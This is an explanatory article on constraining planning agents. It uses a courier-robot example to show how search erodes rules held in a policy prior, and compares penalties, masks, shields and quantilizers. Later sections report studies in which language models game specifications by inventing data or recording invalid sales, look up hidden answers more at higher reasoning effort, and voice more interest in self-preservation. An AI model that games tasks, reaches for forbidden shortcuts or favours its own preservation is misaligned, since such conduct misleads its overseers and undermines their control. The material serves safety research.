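# Where to put a constraint in a planning agent: policy prior, value function, action mask or shield

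## How a planning agent chooses, and the places a rule can sit

A planning agent is a program that chooses its next action by working out where several possible actions would lead and comparing the results. Chess engines work this way, as do many robots and a growing number of systems built on language models. Designers usually want such an agent to follow certain rules while it does its task. They can train the agent until it rarely breaks a rule, subtract points from outcomes that break it, remove forbidden actions from the list the agent considers, or put a separate check between the agent and the world. These methods may produce much the same behavior in an agent that plans very little, but the behavior can diverge as the agent plans more, because a larger search affects each method differently.

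### States, rewards and values

The standard description of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). The world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state (possibly with some chance involved), and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything that bears on what comes next. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the *return* from time t as the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

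G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy. The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

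A courier robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction, where it can cross a forbidden fenced yard or go around it. Only delivery earns a reward, which is 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, crossing takes 17 steps and has a value of about 0.6, while going around takes 23 steps and has a value of about 0.5. Crossing breaks the rule once. If the robot acted only on the policy it learned in training, it would cross 1% of the time and go around 99% of the time.

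The reward favors the short route only because it delivers sooner, and doesn't account for whether the agent trespasses on the yard. To account for trespassing, the designer needs a second number, the *cost*, which counts violations and is kept separate from the reward. Crossing the yard has a cost of 1, and going around it has a cost of 0.

### One search, and where a rule can enter it

An agent could in principle examine every possible future. Murphy estimates the work as (states × actions) to the power of the depth, so three states and two actions give about 60 million combinations at a depth of ten. Monte Carlo tree search avoids most of this work by growing a tree of possible futures mostly along branches that have looked good so far.

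The best-known version is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number that estimates how the game will end. The move probabilities are the *policy prior*. The estimate is one kind of *evaluator*, the general term for anything that scores states, actions or plans during search. "Prior" here means the probabilities that the network supplies before any search. Grill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the word has no Bayesian sense in this context.

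The search consists of many simulations, each of which starts from the current state, the root of the tree. It begins with selection: the program follows actions down the tree, at each state taking the one with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the action's average score so far, P(s,a) its prior probability, N(s) the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) the number of times the search has taken the action there, and c a constant. The product after the plus sign is a bonus for actions that have a high prior and few visits. Suppose c is 1, the root has had one visit, and untried actions start with a score of 0. Going around then totals 0.99 and crossing 0.01, so the first simulation goes around. A rule held in the prior likewise delays when the search tries the forbidden action, but leaves the action available. Grill and colleagues note that the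 prior's influence declines as simulations accumulate.

How the prior affects the search depends on the implementation. AlphaZero gives an untried move a score of 0, the value of a draw. Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an open-source engine descended from AlphaZero, takes the average score of the parent position and lowers it according to how much prior probability the moves already tried account for. The reasoning in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* is that moves with low priors are probably worse. In the courier's case, one visit to the detour would account for 99% of the prior, so crossing would start with a lowered score as well as a tiny bonus. Some tree searches have no prior at all. UCT, the older selection formula that Murphy gives, tries every action once and then adds a bonus that depends only on visit counts, so the formula has no term for a trained habit.

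When a simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, with a branch for each available action. This step is called expansion, and an *action mask* applies here, removing actions before the agent can choose them. Board-game programs use masks to enforce the rules of play. AlphaZero's chess network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 encodable moves, few of which are legal in any one position, so the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the courier's designer masks crossing, the probability of going around rises from 99% to 100%, and the search never visits the missing branch. The designer must still decide how deep in the tree the mask applies. If it applies only at the root, the search can still build plans in which the robot enters the yard at the second step.

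The planner then scores the new state. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game, whereas AlphaZero uses its network's estimate. Murphy describes the prior as controlling how broad the tree grows and the value estimate as controlling how deep it has to go. A penalty fits naturally in the evaluation step, with the evaluator subtracting λ points of reward for each unit of cost, where λ is the *penalty weight*. This makes the rule one term in a sum. The rule can also enter without an explicit λ, when the evaluator is a reward model trained on the judgments of people who dislike trespass.

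In the backup step, the program carries the score back up the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and updating each running average. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural evaluator because its errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while the minimax calculation in older chess engines passes the largest errors up to the root. A program can also back up cost as a separate running average. The designer then sets a *cost budget*, the largest expected total cost a plan may incur, and the search looks for the most reward within it. This kind of problem is called a *constrained MDP*. With a cost budget of zero, a faster delivery cannot make up for the courier entering the yard.

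When its simulations finish, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In matches it plays the most visited move, and in training it picks moves with probability proportional to their visit counts. Its *search budget* in training was 800 simulations per search. A budget can also be a depth or a number of candidate plans, and "stronger search" means a larger budget or a sharper preference for the plan with the top score.

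A *shield* checks the agent's chosen action before it is carried out, and permits, rejects or replaces it. A designer writes or computes the shield separately from the agent. The courier's shield might compare the chosen route with a map of the yard and substitute the detour if the route crosses the yard. If the shield acts only at this point, the search is unchanged and may use its whole budget on a route that the robot will never take. The shield's set of permitted actions can also serve as a mask during expansion, and then the shield and the mask differ mostly in when they are applied.

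AlphaZero's training can weaken a rule that sits only in the prior. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit counts the search produced. If the search overrides the rule when choosing a move, training then shifts the prior toward that move.

### Where the worry comes from

The suspicion that a trained habit will give way to planning comes from a broader argument about advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will at some point start working well in domains far outside their training, but that their alignment, roughly their fit with their designers' intentions, won't carry over with their abilities. He called this the "sharp left turn". In a follow-up post, he added that the turn seems likely to break many of the alignment properties a system has before it. For the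 courier, the worry is that training instilled a habit of going around the yard without making the yard matter to the robot's goal. When the robot starts to plan toward delivery, the habit is only one input to a process that maximizes something else.

Soares says he is summarizing his view there, not arguing for it, and others hold the opposite, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic. A prediction this broad is hard to test, but a planning agent allows a test of one part of it, because an experimenter can hold the prior and the evaluator fixed, raise the search budget and count the violations.

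### How far language models fit the picture

Most interest in this question now concerns language models, and much of the same vocabulary applies to them. A model's trained behavior corresponds to the prior. If a system samples many complete answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, the reward model is the evaluator and the number of samples is the search budget. A model's learned tendency not to delete files without permission is part of the prior, like the courier's 99%.

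Some systems copy the game programs almost exactly. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) describes a search with a language model as the policy, a value network with the same architecture plus a single numerical output, and AlphaZero-style selection. Its actions are longer than single tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), which makes the tree shallower and wider. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large family of such methods and distinguishes rewards used in training, which make lasting changes to the model's parameters, from rewards used in search, which guide a single decision and leave the model unchanged. A designer can therefore use the same reward model to put a rule in the prior, by applying it during training, or in the evaluator, by applying it during search.

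But the fit is imperfect in several ways. In the formulation that Wei and colleagues adopt, the "environment" is just the growing text, and each reasoning step leads to exactly one next state. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem but much less so for an agent that sends emails, where the consequences depend on other people and the agent cannot undo the step. The prior and the evaluator may also be hard to tell apart, since some methods use the same model to propose the steps and score them. A trained aversion could then affect the scores as well as the proposals and be sturdier than the courier's habit, or a blind spot in the proposals could recur in the scores.

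Masks also need adapting, because nobody can list every sentence a model might write. CEDAR, one system in the survey, restricts an agent's behavior with regular-language specifications, which are patterns of permitted sequences that a simple machine can check. It uses counterexamples to repair violations.

The analogy is weakest for long reasoning. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts tree search, which compares alternative paths, with a single decoding pass. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, belongs with the single pass, and Wei and colleagues describe it as following one trajectory. It has no visit counts and often no separate evaluator, and every step is sampled from the trained model. The model may compare options as it writes, and more text may move the conclusion further from its initial tendency,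 but the selection formula above does not predict how far. Findings about tree search are best treated as hypotheses about long reasoning until someone tests them there.

### Three ways a rule can fail under search

A correct rule can be *outweighed* when the search takes it into account but something else counts for more. This can happen to the courier's habit once the search has run enough simulations to reveal the 0.1 advantage of crossing, and to any penalty too small to cancel that advantage. The search is then working as designed, and the fault lies in how much weight the rule has relative to reward. A mask on crossing does not weigh the rule against reward, so it cannot fail in this way.

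An agent can *exploit errors in the rule*. Suppose a learned model predicts the cost of each route but, because it lacked night-time examples, predicts almost no cost for crossing the yard after dark. This error doesn't affect an agent that compares two daytime routes, but one that compares thousands of routes and departure times will tend to choose plans whose cost the model understates, because it can't tell an understated cost from a real advantage. *Overoptimization* occurs when search raises the evaluator's score while the true objective falls. Averaging during backup offers some protection against scattered errors, but little against an error shared by a whole branch of the tree.

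Finally, a plan can *satisfy the rule because the rule doesn't cover it*. The robot's map marks the yard, and the robot cuts through the garden next door, which is off limits for the same reason but missing from the map. The reward hasn't outweighed the rule and the scores are correct, and a stricter mask built on the same map would change nothing. More search makes such a plan easier to find, because the planner compares more routes close to the forbidden one. This failure is also the hardest of the three to detect in an experiment that counts violations with the same map, because the count stays at zero.

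## How search wears down a rule held in the policy prior

The courier robot's policy prior assigns a 99% probability to going around the yard, but its evaluator scores crossing the yard at 0.6 and going around at 0.5. The robot's route therefore depends on how much it searches before it moves. For AlphaZero-style search, a formula describes how fast the prior loses its influence.

### Visit counts as a compromise between prior and value

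The selection formula from the previous section goes by the name PUCT. Written for a single state, with N as the state's visit count and n(a) as the action's, it picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025), PUCT has become the de facto standard for searches with a learned prior, although its designers seem to have found it by experiment.

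*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* later supplied a theory for it. Grill and colleagues showed that as simulations accumulate, the share of visits each action receives tracks the distribution y that maximizes

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ_N · KL(P, y)

The sum is the expected value of choosing actions with probabilities y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it equals Σ P(a)·log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y matches the prior and grows as y takes probability away from actions the prior favors. The multiplier λ_N is the *prior weight*:

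λ_N = c·√N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of available actions. The top of the fraction grows with the square root of N and the bottom with N itself, so once N is large, quadrupling the simulations halves the prior weight. The expected value has no such multiplier and keeps its full force.

The maximizing distribution has a closed form:

y(a) = λ_N · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here α is the only number above the highest Q that makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026) give a short derivation in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The search always visits the action with the highest PUCT total, and each visit shrinks that action's bonus, so the totals converge over time. Suppose they all reach a common value α. Writing n(a) as y(a)·N and ignoring the 1 in the denominator turns the bonus into roughly λ_N·P(a)/y(a), so Q(a) + λ_N·P(a)/y(a)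 = α for every action. Solving for y(a) gives the closed form.

### The courier at larger budgets

Take c = 1.25 and hold the two values fixed at 0.6 and 0.5. At 100 simulations the prior weight is 1.25 × 10 / 102, or 0.123. The shares add up to 1 when α is about 0.627, and crossing then gets 0.123 × 0.01 / 0.027, which is 4.5% of the visits. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Simulations (N) | Prior weight (λ_N) | Share of visits to crossing |
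|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 4.5% |
| 400 | 0.062 | 39% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 88% |

Crossing overtakes the detour in visits at about 600 simulations, when the prior weight has fallen to roughly half the 0.1 gap in value. A program that plays the most visited action, as AlphaZero does in matches, would always take the detour with fewer simulations and always cross with more. A designer who tested the robot at 500 simulations would therefore never see it cross.

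AlphaZero's training compounds the effect because it moves the prior toward the visit counts. If the courier's network copied the 57% exactly, crossing would get 85% of the visits in the next search of 800 simulations and 95% in the one after that.

The search never stops visiting the detour entirely. Frankston and Howard note that in a game with two slot machines, PUCT keeps choosing the worse machine, with a share of visits proportional to 1/√N after N simulations. The courier would need about 1.5 million simulations to bring the detour's share down to 1%, which would exactly reverse its original preference.

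Under the closed form, training a stronger habit of not crossing would barely delay the takeover. Cutting the prior probability of crossing from 1% to 0.01% would delay it by only about 25 simulations.

The closed form assumes the value of crossing is known, but a real search has to try crossing at least once to learn it. Since AlphaZero scores an untried action at 0, the bonus alone has to raise crossing's score above the detour's total score of just over 0.5, which takes about 1,800 simulations with a 1% prior. Until then the robot never crosses, regardless of the figures in the table. After that, the search tries only crossing until it has run about 21,000 simulations in total, and crossing becomes the most visited action at around 3,600.

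This initial delay grows with the inverse square of the prior probability. A prior of 0.1% delays the first try to about 160,000 simulations, and a prior of 0.01% to about 16 million. Grill and colleagues list the delay among AlphaZero's defects, because a good move with a low prior may need very many simulations before the search tries it even once. Their improved version samples actions during the search in proportion to the closed form, which gives rare actions a chance from the start. A designer who relies on a tiny prior to enforce a rule is therefore depending on a delay that other engineers regard as a flaw and are trying to remove.

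Newer selection formulas don't restore the prior's influence either. Weichart derives two that also account for how much an action's results vary, and in both, every prior weight shrinks as N grows. Weichart's variant of PUCT has two such weights, and the one that shrinks more slowly drops out when an action always produces the same result. In that case, with Weichart's constants and the courier's values again held fixed, crossing would take 75% of the visits at 800 simulations instead of 57%.

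Search moves behavior toward whatever the evaluator scores highest, so it wears down a habit only where the evaluator scores another action higher. If the evaluator scored crossing at 0.5 and the detour at 0.6, 800 simulations would instead cut crossing from 1% to 0.3%.

### Picking the best of several samples

Systems built on language models often use a simpler search, keeping the highest-scoring of N complete answers or plans. This is *best-of-N sampling*. Suppose a forbidden plan has prior probability p and the evaluator always scores it above everything else. The system then picks it whenever it turns up at least once, which happens with probability

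1 − (1 − p)^N

This is at most N·p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. The bound holds however bad the evaluator is, since the system can only choose a plan that the model generated.

For the courier, p is 1%. The chance of crossing is 9.6% with 10 samples, 50% with 69, and 63% with 100. Tree search with the same budget of 100 gave crossing 4.5% of the visits even with the values known in advance. The prior loses influence faster in best-of-N because it affects only which plans are sampled. The choice among those plans doesn't depend on how likely each was under the prior.

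The ceiling can also be reassuringly low. If a violation has a one-in-a-million prior probability, best-of-100 sampling has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of selecting it. A designer who knows p and N can multiply them to get this ceiling, but p is hard to measure. Estimating a probability that small takes millions of samples, and the designer needs p for the situation at hand, which may be far higher than the average over a test set.

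Jessica Taylor proposed a planner with such a ceiling built in, which she called a *quantilizer*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where she was a research fellow, summarized the idea in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities.

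The guarantee follows in two steps. The planner rescales a slice with total probability q until it adds up to 1, which multiplies each probability in the slice by 1/q. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and everything below it gets zero. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the base probability of an action and C(a) its cost, which cannot be negative, then

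expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·C(a) = (1/q) × the expected cost under D

With q at 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q at 0.01 it is at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the planner has no information about the costs.

The courier's probability of crossing rises by the maximum factor, 1/q. The courier's top tenth consists of the whole 1% probability of crossing plus nine percentage points of the detour, so a 0.1-quantilizer crosses 10% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer always crosses. The 10% is close to the 9.6% for best-of-10, and 1/q limits the rise in an action's probability much as N does. But the designer chooses q in advance, so more computing power improves the ranking without raising the limit. According to MIRI, Taylor proved quantilizers optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

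The guarantee limits expected harm only to a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it is worth little if people often take the harmful action. It also covers only one choice. If an agent makes three choices in a row with q at 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

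*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines scores that leave out something the designer cares about. If the omission can only make the score too generous, give or take a fixed amount, quantilizers offer the best guarantee. If the score can be too harsh without limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization offers the best guarantee.

Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks. In a pinball video game, an agent can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The score given to the agent left out the true score's penalty for this trick, so any norm against it was present only in the recordings of 380 human games. In all three tasks, quantilizers got a better true score than an agent trained to maximize the given one. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at making a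 simulated figure hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a task about driving a car out of a valley. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, and Carey points out that it assumes access to the true base distribution, whereas the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and a network that imperfectly imitated the best of it.

### Priors that keep their hold

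AlphaZero's prior fades because its weight shrinks with N, and a designer can choose a weight that doesn't. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built a search of this kind for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time. Their program maximizes expected reward minus a *fixed* λ times the divergence from a policy trained on human games. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the one implicit in PUCT, and for a single decision with known values the best distribution is then

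y(a) proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

For the courier with λ at 0.1, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of crossing by e, or about 2.7. The odds go from 1 in 99 to 2.7 in 99, so the robot crosses 2.7% of the time. Further simulations refine its estimates of the two values but don't change this figure. (With the divergence in PUCT's direction, the same fixed weight would give 10%.)

A fixed weight λ on the prior stops a larger search budget from overriding the rule, but it doesn't stop a larger value gap from doing so. If roadworks close the detour and its value drops to 0, the gap becomes 0.6, the odds of crossing rise about 400-fold, and the robot crosses 80% of the time. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 at the original gap has a similar effect, and the robot crosses more than 99% of the time. The designer therefore has to know how large the value gaps will be before choosing λ.

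Jacob and colleagues also prove a general bound: the divergence from the human policy ends up no larger than the maximum reward divided by λ. For the courier, this bound is 10. A robot that *always* crossed would have a divergence of only 4.6, so the bound alone doesn't rule it out. The 2.7% figure comes from solving this particular case.

Their experiments measured how well search programs predict human moves, which gives some idea of how well a prior survives search. In chess, they added a search of 50 simulations to a network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999. With c at 2, the share of human moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. With c at 0.5, which gives the prior less weight, it fell to 52.4%, below the network alone. In Diplomacy, search with a λ of 0.1 kept the imitation policy's accuracy and raised its score by a factor of 1.4, while search without that term scored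 well but predicted human moves badly. These figures are averages over ordinary moves, so a program could match people on half of all moves and still no longer follow a prohibition that matters once in a thousand.

A similar guarantee exists for best-of-N systems. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, consider systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and then choose the highest-scoring answer among the rest. They measure how far the final choice strays from the pool of accepted answers by summing y(a)²/P(a), where P is now the distribution of accepted answers. The sum is 1 when the two distributions are the same. If a system keeps it at or below some limit C, and violations make up a share κ of the pool, the chance of choosing a violation is at most

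κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

With κ at 1% and C at 2, that is about 11%, however many answers the model writes.

A prior of exactly zero is the surest protection in many searches. Best-of-N never samples a plan with a zero prior, a quantilizer gives it no probability, and in the Diplomacy program's formula any use of it would make the divergence infinite. PUCT is less reliable, because an action with a zero prior gets no bonus but still has its starting score of 0. The courier would never try crossing, since the detour is always ahead at 0.5. But in a losing chess position where every other move has a negative score, the search would eventually try the move with the zero prior. Trained networks rarely produce exact zeros, so a designer who wants one usually has to impose it, which amounts to an action mask.

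Some searches consider only actions that the prior suggests. The Diplomacy program considers up to 30 of each player's most likely actions, which excludes bizarre actions but doesn't prevent the search from choosing a bad common one. The search that poorly predicted human moves used the same shortlist.

Frankston and Howard's algorithm uses the prior differently, dividing its simulations among actions in proportion to their prior probabilities. An action that receives no simulations gets a final probability of zero. With 50 simulations, about half of the courier's searches simulate crossing. With 100, all of them do, and the closed form then applies as before. The protection lasts until the budget reaches about 1/p simulations.

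### What experiments on language models have found

For language models, evidence on whether more computation wears down trained rules is still thin, and it points in more than one direction.

Wachi and colleagues ran the cleanest test of extra samples. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each. A safety model, Llama Guard, screened the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged whether the top-ranked answer was harmful. With the Beaver reward model, the share of harmful top-ranked answers rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When the researchers kept the same answers and filter but switched to the Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8%.

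This is consistent with the courier's arithmetic, in which the direction of the change depends on the evaluator. The size of the effect is more surprising. If every prompt had a 9% chance of producing a harmful answer and the reward model always ranked such answers first, 256 samples would make a harmful choice almost certain. But at 256 samples, a harmful answer outscored an available safe one in only 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. A cautious selection method designed to stay close to the original distribution did not always help. With Skywork, it chose harmful answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N.

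Longer reasoning is harder to interpret, because the model proposes and judges its own steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest reported change. The study varied the "reasoning effort" setting on several models while keeping the tasks the same. In one of its benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to repair real software, and in the original version the project's history contained the correct repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked up that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The model still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

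Higher effort also means longer runs, which give an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut. On tasks that the model solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. If those runs are typical and the chance of a lookup per call had stayed constant, the extra length would have raised the rate from 15.9% to only about 28%, so the model seems to have also changed its approach. But nobody had clearly told it not to look up the answer, and a competent programmer might well check a project's history. The experiment shows that a shortcut became more common with effort, which is not quite the same as showing that a trained prohibition failed.

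*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested behavior that is harder to excuse. Its eight settings include a data-entry job with an empty file, where the model can invent the missing article's summary, and a sales job where it can meet its quota by recording an invalid sale. All six models tested at different effort levels exploited such openings more often at high effort than at low. But the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the behavior. In the sales task, Claude models cheated less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models also had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning switched off, which doesn't fit a simple explanation that reasoning makes models behave worse.

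*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers some support for the pessimistic view. Longer reasoning made every tested model worse at deduction puzzles that require keeping track of several constraints. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned longer. The puzzle result suggests that a model may also break a rule because it loses track of it over a long text, without ever weighing it against a reward.

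Other work finds no effect, or the reverse. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to respect the priority of some instructions over others, then made it keep reasoning when it would have stopped. The extra reasoning brought no significant gain on a test of that skill. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models *more* honest, across model sizes and several model families. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones, changing more easily when the question was rephrased, the answer was sampled again or noise was added to the model's internal activity. The paper argues that generating more text tends to return the model to its honest default.

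If that account is right, honesty in these models is more robust than the courier's habit, perhaps because the same network both proposes and evaluates the steps. Yuan and colleagues also report that the written reasoning often predicts the final answer poorly, so reading it may not reveal whether the model took the rule into account.

None of these experiments shows whether longer reasoning wears down a trained rule the way more tree search does in the courier calculation. Testing this would take a model with a clearly trained prohibition, a known reward for breaking it, and a reasoning budget that the experimenter raises while holding everything else fixed.

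Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one does not isolate the effect of longer thinking, because the training differs too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was the first with further training in reasoning. That training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. It changed the models' habits, apart from any effect of how long they think.

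## Cost terms in the value function

Search moves the courier robot toward whichever route the evaluator scores higher, so a designer can try to enforce the rule by changing the scores. The usual method replaces the reward r at each step with a *penalized reward*,

r − λ·c

where c is the step's cost and λ is the penalty weight. The agent then plans exactly as before. With λ at 0.2, crossing the yard scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and loses to the detour at 0.5.

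### How a violation reaches the first decision

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the robot's first choice is between the detour and the road to the yard gate. The road is legal, and at the gate the robot can still turn back and deliver in 30 steps in total, which is worth 0.4. The first simulation down the road stops at the gate, where a value network trained only on deliveries estimates the value as 0.6. A search that ended after this simulation would send the robot to the gate.

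The next simulation continues into the yard and scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Backing this score up to the root lowers the road's average to 0.35. Turning back scores higher than continuing in later simulations, so the average settles near 0.4 and the robot takes the detour without anyone having to mark the road as dangerous.

More search also helps with violations that happen by chance. If 1% of trips along an icy path end with the robot sliding into the yard, there is a 90% chance that ten simulations of the path will include no slide. That chance falls to 37% with 100 simulations and to less than 1% with 500.

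A penalty keeps its influence as simulations accumulate because it is part of Q, whereas a rule in the prior has less and less effect. With λ at 0.2, a larger search would even weaken a learned tendency to cross. These benefits depend on specifying the cost correctly, since more search also finds plans whose cost the evaluator underestimates.

### A penalty is a price

The courier stops crossing only when λ exceeds 0.1, the difference in value between crossing and the detour. A λ of 0.5 is five times that threshold, but the robot still crosses if its owner raises the reward for a delivery from 1 to 10, because the two routes are then worth 6 and 5 and the gap is 1. At the original reward, the robot also crosses if roadworks push the detour's value below 0.1.

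A larger search can have this effect even if the task stays the same. It might find that the yard leads to a second customer, so that one trespass allows two deliveries. More search therefore makes violations more visible but also finds more profitable ones, and λ has to exceed the profit from the most profitable violation it finds.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. It points out that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off without specifying the resulting level of violations. A developer who lowers the coefficient relaxes the rule, but the change can look like routine tuning. Coefficients also transfer badly between tasks, because their effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the sum.

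Sometimes the designer wants a penalty that the agent can trade off against reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should walk around a vase but has to break eggs to make an omelette. A constraint against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty of the right size would still allow the omelette and would protect the vase, since walking around it takes little effort.

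Discounting shrinks the penalty for distant violations. A violation k steps away subtracts γ^k·λ from the value of the first action. Suppose the short route now avoids the yard but ends in a one-way lane. After delivering the parcel, the robot can get out only by trespassing at step 100. With γ at 0.97, the penalty is discounted to about 5% of λ, so λ must exceed 2.1 to cancel the gain of 0.1. If the trespass comes at step 200, λ must exceed 44.

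### Penalty, constraint and strict priority on one example

A *lexicographic* objective ranks plans by safety first and uses reward only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows when such an objective is necessary. Its central axiom, Safety First, concerns a single outcome so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe alternative.

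Under Safety First, the agent needs two numbers because it compares options first by the probability of staying safe and then by expected reward. No single number can represent these preferences. Under a penalty, there is always some risk of trespass at which the courier is indifferent between a sure detour and a gamble on the faster route. With a gain of 0.1 and λ at 0.5, that risk is 20%. Safety First has no such point, because the gamble is better at zero risk and worse at any positive risk.

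An example with ice on the courier's roads shows how the three kinds of rule differ. Even the detour now carries a small risk of sliding into the yard. The robot can also use a path beside the fence, or stop at the junction and deliver nothing. The last three columns give each option's value minus λ times its expected cost.

| Option | Value | Expected cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
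| Cross the yard | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | −1.40 | −59.40 |
| Path beside the fence | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.44 | −2.46 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Stop at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalized robot takes the fence path at λ = 0.5, takes the detour at λ = 2 and stops working at λ = 60.

A constrained robot with a cost budget of 0.02 does best by randomly taking the fence path on a quarter of its trips and the detour on the rest. This uses the whole budget and earns 0.51 on average. With a budget of zero, the robot stops at the junction.

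The lexicographic robot also stops, since no delivery is worth a 1% risk. A zero budget leads to the same choice here, but the two would differ if stopping carried a risk of 0.001. No option would then satisfy the budget, while the lexicographic robot would still choose the safest one.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and suitable discounting always has a deterministic optimal policy that is best from every starting state. Constrained MDPs guarantee neither property. But they concede that goals that really can't be traded off may be uncommon, and that lexicographic problems remain hard to solve. Another difficulty is that reward counts only when options tie on safety. A search that estimates risk from a few hundred simulations will almost never find two options exactly equal, so sampling noise in the safety estimate would decide most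 choices and reward would rarely matter. An earlier algorithm they cite handles this by allowing each objective some slack.

### When a finite penalty reproduces a hard constraint

A large enough penalty can often replace an absolute prohibition. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove this in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) for deterministic systems that must stay out of a set of failure states. They start from the *winning region* (which they call the viability kernel), the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The one-way lane is outside this region, although the robot breaks no rule by entering the lane.

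Once the agent leaves the winning region, it must fail within some number of steps. If T is the longest this can take, every plan that leaves pays at least γ^T·λ. A large enough λ therefore makes leaving worse than staying, wherever the agent is. Apart from a small term for the reward of the step that leaves, the condition is

λ > (G − V) / γ^T

where G is an upper limit on the reward the agent can collect before failing and V is the lowest value of any state in the winning region. Above this threshold, every optimal plan is safe and also earns as much as any safe plan can. Raising λ further changes nothing.

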